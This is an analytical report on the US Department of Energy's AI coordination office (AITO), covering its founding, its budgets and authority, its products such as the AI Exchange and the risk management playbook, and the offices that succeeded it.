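# The US Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office: its record and influence

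## What the office was and what replaced it

The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) was a small headquarters office in the US Department of Energy. Rick Perry, then Secretary of Energy, set it up in September 2019 to coordinate work on artificial intelligence (AI) across the department and its 17 national laboratories. In December 2023 the department dissolved AITO and opened a new coordinating body, the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET). In November 2025 CET became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps (OSTR), and the department created a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ).

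The department matters to AI mainly because of its laboratories and their computers. When Perry founded AITO, the laboratories had four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and the department was building three exascale machines, each able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. Its researchers were already applying AI to the electricity grid, new materials and the treatment of disease, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019). AITO's job was to give some common direction to projects run by many managers.

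### How the department is built

Below the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, three under secretaries divide most of the department's work, according to an organisation chart updated on 3 August 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). The Under Secretary for Science oversees the Office of Science, a large funder of basic research and supercomputing, and four smaller offices. The Under Secretary of Energy is responsible for nuclear power, electricity, oil, gas and geothermal energy. The Under Secretary for Nuclear Security heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the nuclear weapons stockpile, naval reactors and non-proliferation. The department also has staff offices that serve all of it. They include the Chief Information Officer, who is responsible for computer systems, and the Inspector General, the department's independent internal watchdog.

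Programme offices, such as the Office of Science, the Office of Nuclear Energy and the Office of Electricity, hold most of the department's money. Each has its own budget, managers and research agenda, and pays the laboratories to carry out projects. A headquarters office with no research budget can ask those managers to share their plans or drop a duplicate project, but it has little to withhold if they decline.

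Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, so the typical laboratory scientist is not a federal employee, and instructions from Washington arrive through a contract. The Under Secretary for Science oversees 13 of the 17 laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of the Under Secretary for Science*. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the NNSA. Congress created the NNSA with a degree of independence. Its staff answer to the Secretary through their own administrator, and officials elsewhere in the department cannot direct them. The NNSA also has its own chief information officer, general counsel and budget office, so anyone who wants a single AI policy for the whole department has to negotiate with both sets of offices.

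Under the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), an AI Governance Board deals with questions that cut across offices. The Deputy Secretary chairs the board and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The plan made the director of CET the board's secretariat, responsible for preparing issues for decision and recording the results. The board is required to meet only once a year. It can make recommendations towards a joint AI budget request, but this does not change the programme offices' own budgets. All its members must be federal employees. Laboratory staff, who do most of the department's AI research, may offer individual advice but may not take part in decisions, and the board must avoid inviting the same outsiders regularly.

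A December 2025 policy, the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also provides for little central control. Each office assesses its own AI needs, contractors stay under the rules that already bound them, and most basic and applied research falls outside the policy. The one real central power is over "high-impact" AI uses, roughly those with serious consequences for people's rights or safety, which nobody may deploy without the chief AI officer's approval. That power belongs to the officer personally, and the coordinating office (by then OSTR) supports the officer together with the Chief Information Officer's staff.

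Both documents postdate AITO, but the division of money and authority they reflect is much older. AITO faced the same programme offices, contractors and NNSA before federal agencies had to have a chief AI officer.

### AITO's founding and mandate

Perry announced AITO on Friday 6 September 2019 (a later department notice puts its creation a day earlier). He presented it as a response to President Trump's call for a national AI strategy. The office would be a "coordinating hub", and Perry said it would concentrate existing efforts and help American researchers get access to federal data, models and supercomputers. Few other details were public. According to *DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology's 'Golden Age'*, an article in the government technology trade outlet FedScoop, the staff consisted of nine employees on loan from other parts of the department, who expected to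 add more people as resources became available. The office reported to Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science.

This reporting line put AITO inside one branch of the department it was meant to coordinate. During Trump's first term, the department had divided its science and applied energy offices between two under secretaries (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*). Dabbar oversaw the Office of Science, while the offices for nuclear power, electricity and fossil fuels reported to the other under secretary and the NNSA to a third official.

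The department's description of AITO nonetheless became more ambitious within months. In February 2020 it called AITO the central body for developing, coordinating and applying AI, and wrote that the office would be "coordinating and overseeing efforts across the enterprise". By December 2020 AITO had a web page, the Department of Energy's *About the Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, which set out a much larger vision of making the department the government's "lead agency in the civilian use of artificial intelligence". AITO's mission was to speed up the delivery of AI tools, scale up AI development across the department, synchronise how different offices used AI, and form more partnerships with public and private bodies. However, neither the February announcement nor the web page mentions any power over another office's budget or projects, and it is hard to see how AITO could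 have overseen anything without the consent of the offices concerned.

For its first five months AITO had no permanent director. Dabbar swore in Cheryl Ingstad as its first on 4 February 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020). Ingstad came from the manufacturer 3M, where she had led the commercialisation of research on AI and machine learning, and had earlier worked on information operations at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Dan Brouillette had succeeded Perry as Secretary by the time she took office. Pamela Isom became director in August 2021, under President Biden. The office served under three secretaries and two presidents in its first two years, and this turnover probably made its work harder because it depended on the backing of senior officials.

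### The changes of December 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the department to create an office to coordinate its work on critical and emerging technologies. AITO was already responsible for coordinating the department's AI work, but the department did not use it as the basis for the new office. In November 2023 the Inspector General recorded a plan to move AITO into the Office of Science.

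CET opened in December. *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (Taylor, 2023) reports that its job was to coordinate research on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors across the laboratories, develop partnerships with universities and industry, and inform policy. Helena Fu became its director and, at the same time, the department's chief AI officer, a post that Biden's order also required. Fu had worked on technology at the White House National Security Council and on international cooperation at the Office of Science.

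FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the department had dissolved AITO and said other parts of the department would absorb its work, in particular the Office of Science and the Office of the Chief Information Officer. The statement does not list CET among the main recipients. Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer, was the department's new responsible AI official, the person who answers for its compliance with federal principles on trustworthy AI (AI that meets stated standards such as reliability, transparency, security and accountability). The November plan therefore describes only part of what happened. CET took over the role of coordinating AI across the department, while the Office of Science and the Chief Information Officer's staff each took on some of AITO's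 work.

CET's role was close to AITO's original one. In an interview for The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department* in January 2024, Fu said the office would do no research itself and would focus on "setting a vision". CET also led the development of AI governance for the department and the laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*. It differed from AITO in that its director was also the chief AI officer, at least at the start, and AI was one of four technologies it covered.

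### The reorganisation of November 2025

On 20 November 2025 the department announced a wider reorganisation, in which CET became OSTR and AIQ appeared as a new office. Both came under the Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, a former IBM executive. *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart*, by McDonald, Hantson and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists OSTR as the former CET and AIQ as a new office that will lead the department's work on supercomputers and AI.

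This was less clear at the time. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that AIQ might include some of CET's functions and that OSTR might only house the department's reports on future technology. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

OSTR has "primary responsibility for coordinating across the Department and national laboratories" on AI, quantum and other emerging technologies, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps*, part of its budget documents for the 2027 fiscal year. It also draws up technology roadmaps, which set research priorities, benchmarks and responsibilities. Its director serves as deputy chief AI officer. The budget tables list OSTR under a code ending in "CET", which suggests continuity.

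By contrast, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* describes AIQ as the programme office for the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme that Trump launched by executive order four days after the reorganisation. AIQ is to support AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, align investments and track results. The administration requested $1.2 billion for it in 2027, compared with $3 million for OSTR. The two remits overlap because AIQ's tasks for 2027 include a department-level strategy for combining conventional supercomputing, AI and quantum computing, which would be difficult to write without covering topics that belong in OSTR's roadmaps.

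The reorganisation also reduced how much of the department the coordinating office could reach through its own superior. According to McKenzie, in January 2025 the Under Secretary for Science oversaw the nuclear, electricity, fossil and renewable energy offices as well as the Office of Science. Since November 2025 those energy programmes have been outside that chain of command, which leaves OSTR in much the same position as AITO in 2019.

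### Names and leaders in late 2026

The August 2026 chart still lists OSTR and AIQ under those names. In September, however, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. By 24 November the Department of Energy was using the new term throughout its *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the first year of the Genesis Mission. AIQ may well have been renamed by now, but the chart predates the order and can't confirm it.

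Gil remains Under Secretary for Science and leads the Genesis Mission; Zhang (2026) interviewed him in both roles in November for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The leadership below him is less clear. GovCIO Media's list of federal AI leaders, last updated on 19 October 2026, gives the department's chief AI officer as "Unknown". It lists Fu as deputy chief AI officer and, based on a LinkedIn profile, as director of CET, a name the department dropped almost a year earlier. Since the deputy's post goes with the directorship of OSTR, Fu probably runs OSTR. The list names no director for AIQ.

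### What "the successor" means

AITO has several possible successors. CET and then OSTR took over the purpose for which Perry founded the office, while the Office of Science and the Chief Information Officer's staff took over most of its work. AIQ comes closest to the ambition of AITO's 2020 vision, because it has a national programme to run.

The Department of Energy's undated web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* describes an office with AITO's name but an entirely different mission. This office would establish a "Scientific Superintelligence Lab" to pool data from the 17 laboratories, train open-source AI models on it and explore automated laboratories. The page lists Ritankar Das, an entrepreneur who had joined the department as chief technology officer for AI, as head of the team. Its contact details still read "The Office of Placeholder", and the August 2026 chart has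 no such office. It looks more like a new plan using AITO's name than a revival of AITO.

CET is the strongest candidate for AITO's main successor, because coordination was AITO's founding purpose and the line from CET to OSTR is well documented. But the department sent AITO's work mainly to other offices, so crediting AITO with any of CET's achievements requires separate evidence that it influenced them.

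Assessments of AITO differ on three questions. The first is whether it produced anything lasting, such as its internal database of AI projects (the AI Exchange) or its guidance on managing AI risks. The second is whether any director could have coordinated the department with the office's staff, budget and place in the hierarchy. The third is whether AITO or CET influenced later policy. The department proposed FASST, a large AI programme for the laboratories, in 2024, and the Genesis Mission followed a year later, but both might have come out of the laboratories and the Office of Science without help from a coordinating office.

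## The case that the office did useful work

Pamela Isom, AITO's director under President Biden, made the fullest case for the office. In an April interview with The Business of Government (2022), a publication of the IBM Center for The Business of Government, she said its mission was to make the department "a world leading AI enterprise" by speeding up the development and adoption of trustworthy AI. One of AITO's teams reviewed the department's AI investments, looked for gaps and ran workshops on managing risk. Another built partnerships, worked on a department-wide strategy and ran a new AI Advancement Council. Isom said the office was "more focused on impact than inventory". A few months later, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2022), an entry in the federal data catalogue, described AITO as "the connective tissue for all things AI" at the department.

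There is a reasonable argument that a small central office can cheaply write shared guidance and keep track of AI projects across the department. A nuclear engineer and a grid analyst may both train models on unrepresentative data, but neither has much reason to write guidance for the other, or even to know that the other's project exists.

*Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2022), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, also credits AITO with forming partnerships with intelligence agencies, improving relations and holding joint workshops with the laboratories, and working on White House initiatives. However, the Inspector General prepared the report in coordination with the offices it covered, so the list probably draws heavily on AITO's own account. The report also presents the Exascale Computing Project as an example of the collaborations AITO helped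 to form, although the department was already building exascale machines when Perry founded the office. AITO's own products are better evidence, judged by whether the office finished them, whether anyone used them and whether the department kept them after 2023.

### The AI Exchange

AITO's first useful finding was how little the department knew about its own AI work. In November 2019 the office presented figures to the Research and Technology Investment Committee, a group of research leaders that the Deputy Secretary had set up to coordinate priorities. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2021), recorded AI investment had risen from $102.8 million in the 2019 fiscal year to an estimated $161.9 million in 2020, an increase of 57%. These totals left out research that the laboratories funded from their discretionary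 budgets and work that outside partners paid for. AITO had also identified almost 300 AI projects, which it estimated were only about half of those planned, under way or recently completed.

Following the committee's guidance, AITO built the AI Exchange, a database meant to cover all of the department's AI projects. Margaret Lentz, who developed it with two colleagues, won a government award for the work in 2020, according to a January 2021 copy of the department's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page. In November 2021 offices and laboratories were still checking and updating the database's information from 2019, and AITO had assigned a coordinator to manage it.

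Two years later the Department of Energy's Inspector General reported that the AI Exchange held over 1,800 projects and more than 530 use cases, of which the department had released more than 180 to the public. AITO's 2019 estimate implied about 600 projects, a third as many. Some of the increase must reflect better reporting and some the growth of AI research, but the figures don't separate the two. The Inspector General gave no breakdown by laboratory or office, so the public list could represent the whole department or mainly one or two laboratories that were unusually diligent about reporting.

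AITO finished the AI Exchange, and the department used it to count its AI projects, but it is less clear that anyone used it to coordinate them. Neither Isom nor the Inspector General named a project that an office had merged, dropped or funded because of the database. In 2023 the Inspector General still thought AI investments looked specific to individual programmes and sites.

The database doesn't seem to have outlasted AITO for long. By 2025 the Chief Information Officer's staff were using a general tool for IT surveys to collect the AI use-case inventory, which every federal agency has to compile. They then reviewed the entries with CET before sending them to the White House budget office. The Department of Energy's 2025 compliance plan, which describes this process, does not mention the AI Exchange. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists two recent achievements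 in tracking AI resources: the inventory and an "AI Hub" of training materials and case studies. Neither is a database of research projects like the one AITO had set out to build.

The inventory itself is more likely to be a lasting contribution. The compliance plan dates the department's annual inventories from 2021, when AITO was running the AI Exchange, while the strategy dates them from 2023. The earlier date is more plausible because the order that required inventories came in December 2020. If that date is right, AITO helped start a routine that the department still follows, although the office claimed to care more about impact than inventory.

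### The council, the strategy and the First Five Consortium

The committee that received AITO's figures in 2019 no longer existed by November 2021. In 2022 AITO announced the AI Advancement Council. The Inspector General described the purpose of both bodies in almost the same words, as coordinating research priorities and getting more out of investment decisions, so the council filled the gap the committee had left. Isom expected it to help govern AI risks as well, but neither Isom nor the Inspector General described a decision it had made.

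The council outlasted AITO, at least formally. The department's 2025 strategy lists it among the bodies the department intends to strengthen. But the compliance plan issued the same month makes the AI Governance Board the "principal forum" for coordinating AI and does not mention the council, so the council's remaining role is probably small.

AITO also coordinated an AI strategy for the 2022 to 2025 fiscal years. Fifteen programme offices and 11 of the 17 laboratories took part, along with the NNSA and the Western Area Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams. AITO couldn't order any of them to contribute, so getting them to take part was an achievement. The strategy came late, though. In April 2022, halfway through the first fiscal year it covered, Isom was still describing it as a priority to develop.

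The strategy's effect is harder to establish. In November 2023 the Inspector General found that the department had broad AI goals but no detailed roadmap for reaching them. The department issued its next AI strategy in October 2025, just after the earlier one expired. The new strategy's introduction does not mention the earlier one.

The First Five Consortium left even less behind. AITO, under Cheryl Ingstad, announced it on 18 August 2020 as a partnership to develop AI tools that would help first responders save lives and property. The Inspector General's reports of 2021, 2022 and 2023 do not include it in their accounts of AITO's progress. In 2022 Isom, then AITO's director, made the case for the office without bringing up the consortium, and mentioned emergency responders only as people who might use AI on portable devices. The consortium may have produced something useful for its members,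 but the director's omission makes it hard to count as a lasting success.

### Executive Order 13960

Isom's other main claim was that AITO made the department's AI more trustworthy. The legal basis for this work was Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order set nine principles for the government's use of AI. Agencies had to name someone responsible for applying them, list their AI uses each year, check those uses against the principles, and correct or retire any that fell short. The order exempted national security systems and AI research and development, so it did not cover most of the laboratories' work.

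AITO took on the role of the department's responsible AI official, which included planning how to comply and, if necessary, retiring systems. This gave the office a firmer mandate than coordination alone, but the Inspector General's reports give no example of it retiring a system or forcing a change to one.

In 2022 Isom set up a Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force with members from across the department. Its most ambitious idea was permanent teams for independent verification and validation, in which people who had not built a system would test whether it worked as intended. AITO was also developing tools to audit AI systems and certify them as trustworthy. The department has since seemed to take a different route. Under the 2025 compliance plan, its risk reviews start from what the owners of AI systems report about them.

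### The AI Risk Management Playbook

The most substantial product of this work was the AI Risk Management Playbook, a searchable collection of AI risks with advice on reducing each one. AITO wrote it in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to AITO's slides in the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness* (2021), department staff could use an internal version with more than 100 risks by October 2021. They could filter the risks by a person's role in a project, by the principles of Executive Order 13960, or by stage of development, from buying hardware to monitoring a finished model. MeriTalk's *DoE Director on Agency's Plan to Advance Trustworthy AI* reported that Isom promoted the playbook at a conference that month.

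AITO released the public version of its AI Risk Management Playbook in August 2022, before the 2023 fiscal year began. That March, MeriTalk's *DoE to Release AI Risk Management Playbook in FY2023* had quoted Isom as saying that the playbook would appear during that fiscal year and that NIST would integrate aspects of it into its own work. Cooper's *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development* (2022) reported Isom as saying that the playbook should complement existing frameworks rather than replace them. AITO released it while NIST, which would set the national standard, was still drafting its own AI Risk Management Framework.

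A post on the playbook, Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook*, counted 138 risks and sorted them by principle:

| Principle in Executive Order 13960 | Risks in the playbook |
|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 |
| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 |
| Accountable | 14 |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 |
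| Regularly monitored | 8 |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 |
| Understandable | 6 |
| Transparent | 5 |

Just over half of the risks concern whether a system works and whether it is secure. This emphasis suits a department that looks after power grids and nuclear weapons. The post recommended the playbook to lawyers as a guide to which risks to examine first in AI deals, so the playbook had at least some readers outside government.

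Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Scientific Artifacts* is a web page with a long table of AI risks and mitigations. It is probably a copy or adaptation of the playbook, because it has the same structure and refers to "the AIRMP" and a department order on privacy. One entry is about a poorly defined "model universe", the population that a model should cover. If the training data do not represent that population, the model may be biased against people missing from the data.

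Suppose an energy office wants to predict which households will suffer most in a power cut, and trains a model on records from large city utilities. The model may work badly for rural households, and officials could then send help to the wrong places. The entry has four recommendations for avoiding this:

- Define the population precisely, so that the team can find data on every community the model may affect.
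- Check that the model's design accounts for all of these groups.
- Write down what fairness means in this case, for example that predictions should be about as accurate for rural households as for urban ones.
- Ask a diverse group of technical and business staff to review the design, together with people from the affected population.

Another entry, on unrepresentative data, recommends that the team test whether its sample matches the population, check how much the results depend on the sampling method, and use weighted models to correct for selection bias.

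This is sensible advice, and a team that followed it would probably notice the missing rural households. But the entry sets no limit on how inaccurate a model may be for one group, and gives nobody the power to stop a project that ignores the advice. The playbook was a non-binding reference guide. Parts of the Oak Ridge table are also poorly suited to a government department. One entry has an AI advisory board reporting to the "Board of Directors", which the department doesn't have. Another suggests a particular company's cloud security service.

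The Oak Ridge page is the best sign that a laboratory found the playbook worth keeping. It doesn't show how many teams consulted the playbook or whether any changed a model as a result. Isom had planned public meetings to gather feedback and another release with more features, but the Inspector General's description of the playbook in November 2023 mentions neither.

### What happened to the governance work

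The playbook appeared three months before ChatGPT, and the department soon needed advice on generative AI, which was not the playbook's focus. The Chief Information Officer's staff published a *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reference Guide* in August 2023, while AITO still existed. More than 30 offices, sites and laboratories contributed to the second version, and the department planned a third in 2025. Like the playbook, the guide covers risks and good practice. It has lasted longer and seems to have replaced the playbook within the department.

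CET inherited stronger rules than AITO had worked with. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to identify AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety and to apply minimum safeguards. CET's compliance plan of September 2024 explained how the department would do this. By December its AI governance team had reviewed PolicyAI, a project applying AI to environmental reviews, and decided that it fell into neither category, according to slides from the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP, 2024). The project team planned to update the review as it added features. According to the slides, PolicyAI also followed the department's generative AI guide. This is only one case, and the project's own favourable account, but it shows officials applying a governance process to a specific tool. There is no comparable example for AITO's playbook.

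In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the two categories with one, "high-impact" AI. The department wrote a checklist for identifying such uses, and the Chief Information Officer's staff planned to ask for it when reviewing AI purchases. Offices also have to report high-impact uses in the annual inventory. If the owner of a high-impact use cannot put the minimum safeguards in place, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver or may have to end the use. This is close to AITO's task under Executive Order 13960, but a named official now makes the decision and the consequence for falling short is clearer.

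The 2025 compliance plan relies on NIST's framework and its accompanying playbook for general guidance on risk, and doesn't mention AITO's playbook. Isom said NIST would use parts of AITO's work. If it did, some of AITO's advice may have returned to the department through NIST's guidance, but Isom's statement alone doesn't establish this.

The department's 2025 strategy presents the new arrangement as a deliberate choice. The Chief Information Officer's staff, CET and the chief AI officer lead AI governance together, and the department chose to establish a board "rather than a dedicated, singular office". By then the department still had the inventory and the aim of trustworthy AI, but it had dropped the idea that one office should be in charge of both.

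## The case that it lacked the money and authority to coordinate

From 2020 to 2022 AITO received at most $2.5 million a year, and the department's descriptions of its mandate included no control over other offices' AI projects. The Inspector General made this case most persistently, describing the department's AI investment as uncoordinated or fragmented in three consecutive annual reports and asking for more resources for AITO. But the department may be so decentralised that an office with more money and authority would have struggled too.

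### The budget

AITO had $2.5 million and seven staff in the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Request* (2020). The money came from Departmental Administration, a general account for headquarters functions. For 2021 the administration asked Congress for a separate appropriation of $4.9 million, enough for 12 staff. Congress provided $2.5 million again for 2021 and only $1.0 million for 2022, according to the department's *Summary by Organization*.

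CET had even less money of its own. The Department of Energy's *Critical and Emerging Technology (CET)*, a chapter of the 2026 budget request, shows no enacted funds for the office in 2024 or 2025. The administration asked for $2.0 million and six staff for 2026, but Congress does not seem to have agreed. The Department of Energy's *Organization Summary* for 2027 lists no enacted 2026 funds for OSTR, which CET had become.

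| Fiscal year | Office | Requested | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AITO | – | $2.5 million (7 staff) |
| 2021 | AITO | $4.912 million (12 staff) | $2.5 million |
| 2022 | AITO | – | $1.0 million |
| 2023 | AITO | $2.608 million | – |
| 2024 | CET | – | None |
| 2025 | CET | – | None |
| 2026 | CET | $2.0 million (6 staff) | None |
| 2027 | OSTR | $3.0 million | – |

A dash means these documents do not give the figure. The 2023 table, for example, was prepared before Congress decided that year's budget. "None" means the office had no budget line of its own, so other accounts may have funded it.

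These sums were tiny next to the spending AITO had to coordinate. Congress told the Office of Science to spend at least $120 million on AI and machine learning in 2022 (Thomas 2022, *DOE Office of Science Budget*). AITO's $1.0 million was 0.8% of that, and the Office of Science was only one of the offices funding AI. For 2023, the administration requested nearly $170 million for AI at the Office of Science, about 65 times its request for AITO.

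A low ratio doesn't prove that AITO was underfunded, because coordination costs far less than supercomputers, and AITO released its public risk playbook in its lowest-funded year on record. But at the costs per head in AITO's own 2020 and 2021 figures, $1.0 million would have covered the salaries and benefits of only three to five staff, with nothing left for travel or contractors. AITO may also have had leftover funds or borrowed staff. Even so, a team of roughly that size could hardly have followed the department's AI projects closely enough to spot many duplicates, since the AI Exchange eventually listed over 1,800 projects.

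Besides funding the five extra staff, the 2021 request would have raised AITO's spending on contractors from $200,000 to $1.3 million. The contractors would have helped coordinate data and AI test facilities across the laboratories, supported regular workshops on the department's AI priorities, and worked on AI memory and hardware. AITO's budget stayed flat, so it probably had to drop or shrink most of this work.

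More staff would still not have given AITO any research money. The whole request was for "program direction", the budget category for salaries and running costs. AITO could point out a gap between two offices' research programmes, but it couldn't fund either office to fill it.

### Staff on loan

AITO began with nine employees on loan from other parts of the department, and CET planned to keep borrowing staff even if Congress approved its budget. Under the 2026 request, a small permanent staff would lead on each technology, with help from employees on loan from department programs, the national laboratories, or both. Since CET had no budget line throughout 2024 and 2025, its staff must have been paid from other accounts, most likely while on loan. The Department of Energy does not identify who paid them.

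Borrowed staff are useful to a coordinating office because someone from Oak Ridge or the Office of Nuclear Energy knows which projects are under way there and whom to call about them. But the lender can usually recall its employee, and a detailee who expects to return has some reason not to press the home office too hard.

Offices probably found it harder to lend staff in 2025, because the department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees that year, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, and a government-wide hiring freeze lasted from January to October. Under the 2026 request, CET's six permanent staff were to coordinate expertise from 12 named offices and all 17 laboratories. A quarter of the $2.0 million would have gone to shared charges such as office space and computers.

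Congress may not be much keener on a large central AI office. The administration's $1.2 billion request for AIQ in 2027 would reuse unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* instead describes the sum as a reallocation from the Office of Science. The House spending bill left AIQ unfunded and gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than requested. The bill was not a final budget, but it suggests that the House would rather fund AI through an established programme office.

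### What the offices could order

Perry created AITO through a secretarial order, an internal instruction from the head of the department. In November 2020, the department's Office of Inspector General wrote that the order made AITO a "central point of coordination" for AI and gave it a part in the department's responsibilities for the energy sector and in supporting its national security work. That description includes no power to direct another office's spending, approve its projects or issue instructions to a laboratory.

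The budget text uses stronger language. It has programme offices and laboratories "engage AITO in oversight of funded AI projects", but the stated purpose is "transparency and shared learning". In practice, an office would tell AITO what it was doing, and AITO would pass on anything useful to others. The text also let AITO define the department's AI strategy, lead working groups and identify gaps. None of these tasks required another office to change its plans.

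The AI Exchange is a test of AITO's authority, because a database of projects is useful only if people report their projects to it. By November 2020 AITO had "proposed a directive to Department leadership" that would require fuller reporting. It would not have needed to ask if it could have required this itself. A year later the Inspector General's account of the database no longer mentioned the proposal. The department may have rejected the directive, delayed it or found another way to get the data, but there is no sign that AITO got the power it had asked for.

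AITO had also lost its best access to the people who did have power. The investment committee that heard its findings in 2019 met quarterly, and its members could have agreed to share a project or stop paying for a duplicate, then used their own budgets to do so. The committee no longer existed by November 2021, and AITO had no regular meeting of this kind for at least part of the time before the new council of 2022.

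AITO's firmer mandate under Executive Order 13960 did not cover research. CET's formal position was only a little better. Under the 2026 budget text, CET is supposed to ensure "a unified Departmental voice" on emerging technologies. It could, for instance, prepare a common position for the White House, but the text gives it no means of settling a disagreement between the Office of Science and the NNSA. CET's director had more influence as chief AI officer, mainly over how the department used AI in its operations.

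Neither office seems to have had the power to direct spending, approve research projects or bind a laboratory to its decisions. They could still have had influence, and AITO did persuade most of the laboratories to help with its strategy. But AITO depended on persuasion, and an office that saw no benefit in cooperating could probably ignore it with few consequences.

### The Inspector General's verdicts

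In November 2020, the Inspector General listed AI among the department's most serious management challenges in a required annual report, and wrote that the department's AI investment had been "largely uncoordinated". Offices paid for AI from general research or operating budgets, so AI projects competed with quantum computing and exascale machines for the same money. Quantum and supercomputing projects that advanced AI often did so as a side benefit. The Inspector General thought this "balkanized approach" could cause the department to miss chances to combine its resources.

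The November 2021 report repeated this passage almost word for word. In November 2022 the Inspector General changed "uncoordinated" to "fragmented" but kept most of the explanation, even though the same report credited AITO with real progress. This repetition makes the reports weaker evidence of a trend. They show that the Inspector General still considered the problem serious, but not that anyone measured coordination again each year and found no improvement.

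The Inspector General asked for more resources in all three reports. The 2020 request was for money for AITO's staff and for research projects that crossed office boundaries. The 2021 request was again for staff resources, and the 2022 request was for "resources and support of the AITO". These requests make it harder to use the reports as evidence against AITO, because the Inspector General seems to have seen a stronger AITO as part of the solution. However, the requests, like the reports' praise for AITO, may partly reflect AITO's own views.

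In November 2023 the criticism shifted from investment to governance, when the Inspector General found "little enterprise level clarity" about the policies and frameworks that would govern AI across the department. The Inspector General warned that without common minimum standards the department might not keep up with new ethical and security concerns, and wanted it to clarify how responsibility for AI related to responsibility for data, cybersecurity and IT. These findings count more heavily against AITO than the earlier criticism of investment, because the office had been working on trustworthy AI for over two years. But the department was planning to add staff when it moved AITO into the Office of Science, which suggests its leaders thought the office was too small.

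The coordinating office was less prominent in the next two reports. The heading of the AI challenge had named AITO every year from 2020 to 2023. In November 2024 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General titled the challenge "Playing a Leadership Role", without naming an office. The December 2025 report lists only the Chief Information Officer's staff as the primary office for its technology chapter, although CET had inherited the coordinating role and had just become OSTR.

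MeriTalk summarised the December 2025 report as finding that the department "lacks an enterprise-wide framework" for AI. The Inspector General's report says, a little more mildly, that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework", which implies that its framework was missing or inadequate. The report describes the department's AI strategy and compliance plan as still in development, but the department had issued both by October. The Inspector General probably gathered some of the information before then, and the report does not assess the AI Governance Board that the plan describes.

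The report is also unclear about data management. It credits the department with having "implemented an enterprise data management system", but on the next page identifies a need for one, with a catalogue and shared definitions. The two passages may refer to different things, but the report covers every major problem in the department in ten pages, which leaves little room to explain. *Crosscuts*, part of the department's 2027 budget documents, maintains that the department manages AI risks through frameworks set out in its strategy and policy. Neither document offers evidence of how well those frameworks work.

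These reports all summarize management risks, drawing on earlier audits and conversations with officials, and none compares the department with and without AITO. The first appeared only 14 months after Perry founded the office, so the lack of coordination it described mostly predated AITO. The reports are good evidence that the department had a coordination problem the whole time AITO existed, but weak evidence of how much AITO reduced it.

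### A weak office or a decentralised department

In cybersecurity, the department had a central office with far more money and a clearer mandate than AITO. Congress gave the Chief Information Officer $197 million in 2022, almost 200 times AITO's budget. Much of that probably paid for running computer systems, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but the Chief Information Officer did not lack staff in the way AITO did. The department also has a formal order on cybersecurity, although the order lets the heads of offices adapt security measures to their own needs.

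Even so, the Inspector General described much the same problem. In November 2023 it reported that some sites followed cybersecurity instructions from the local federal office overseeing them, but not from the Chief Information Officer. Some resisted central efforts as "unfunded mandates". In 2024 the Inspector General found that four of the six sites it reviewed had not fully adopted federal security standards more than four years after their publication. More than 80% of the 101 systems tested were still based on outdated requirements.

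A later audit by the accounting firm KPMG supports this. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) contains only the highlights because the full report includes sensitive information. KPMG found outdated contract terms, an incomplete data strategy and no comprehensive inventory of information systems. The department accepted all 11 recommendations. The audit is stronger evidence than the annual summaries because it examined specific controls, and it suggests that a bigger budget alone would not have been enough for AITO.

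AITO may even have done better than the Chief Information Officer's larger office on one similar task. During 2023 the Chief Information Officer's staff tried to document the data systems and data analysis in use across the department, but according to the Inspector General, the results "were not sufficient or even usable". By then the AI Exchange had at least produced a usable count of AI projects. The comparison isn't fair, because the Inspector General did not check the quality of AITO's entries, but it suggests that a small office relying on goodwill could sometimes get information out of the laboratories.

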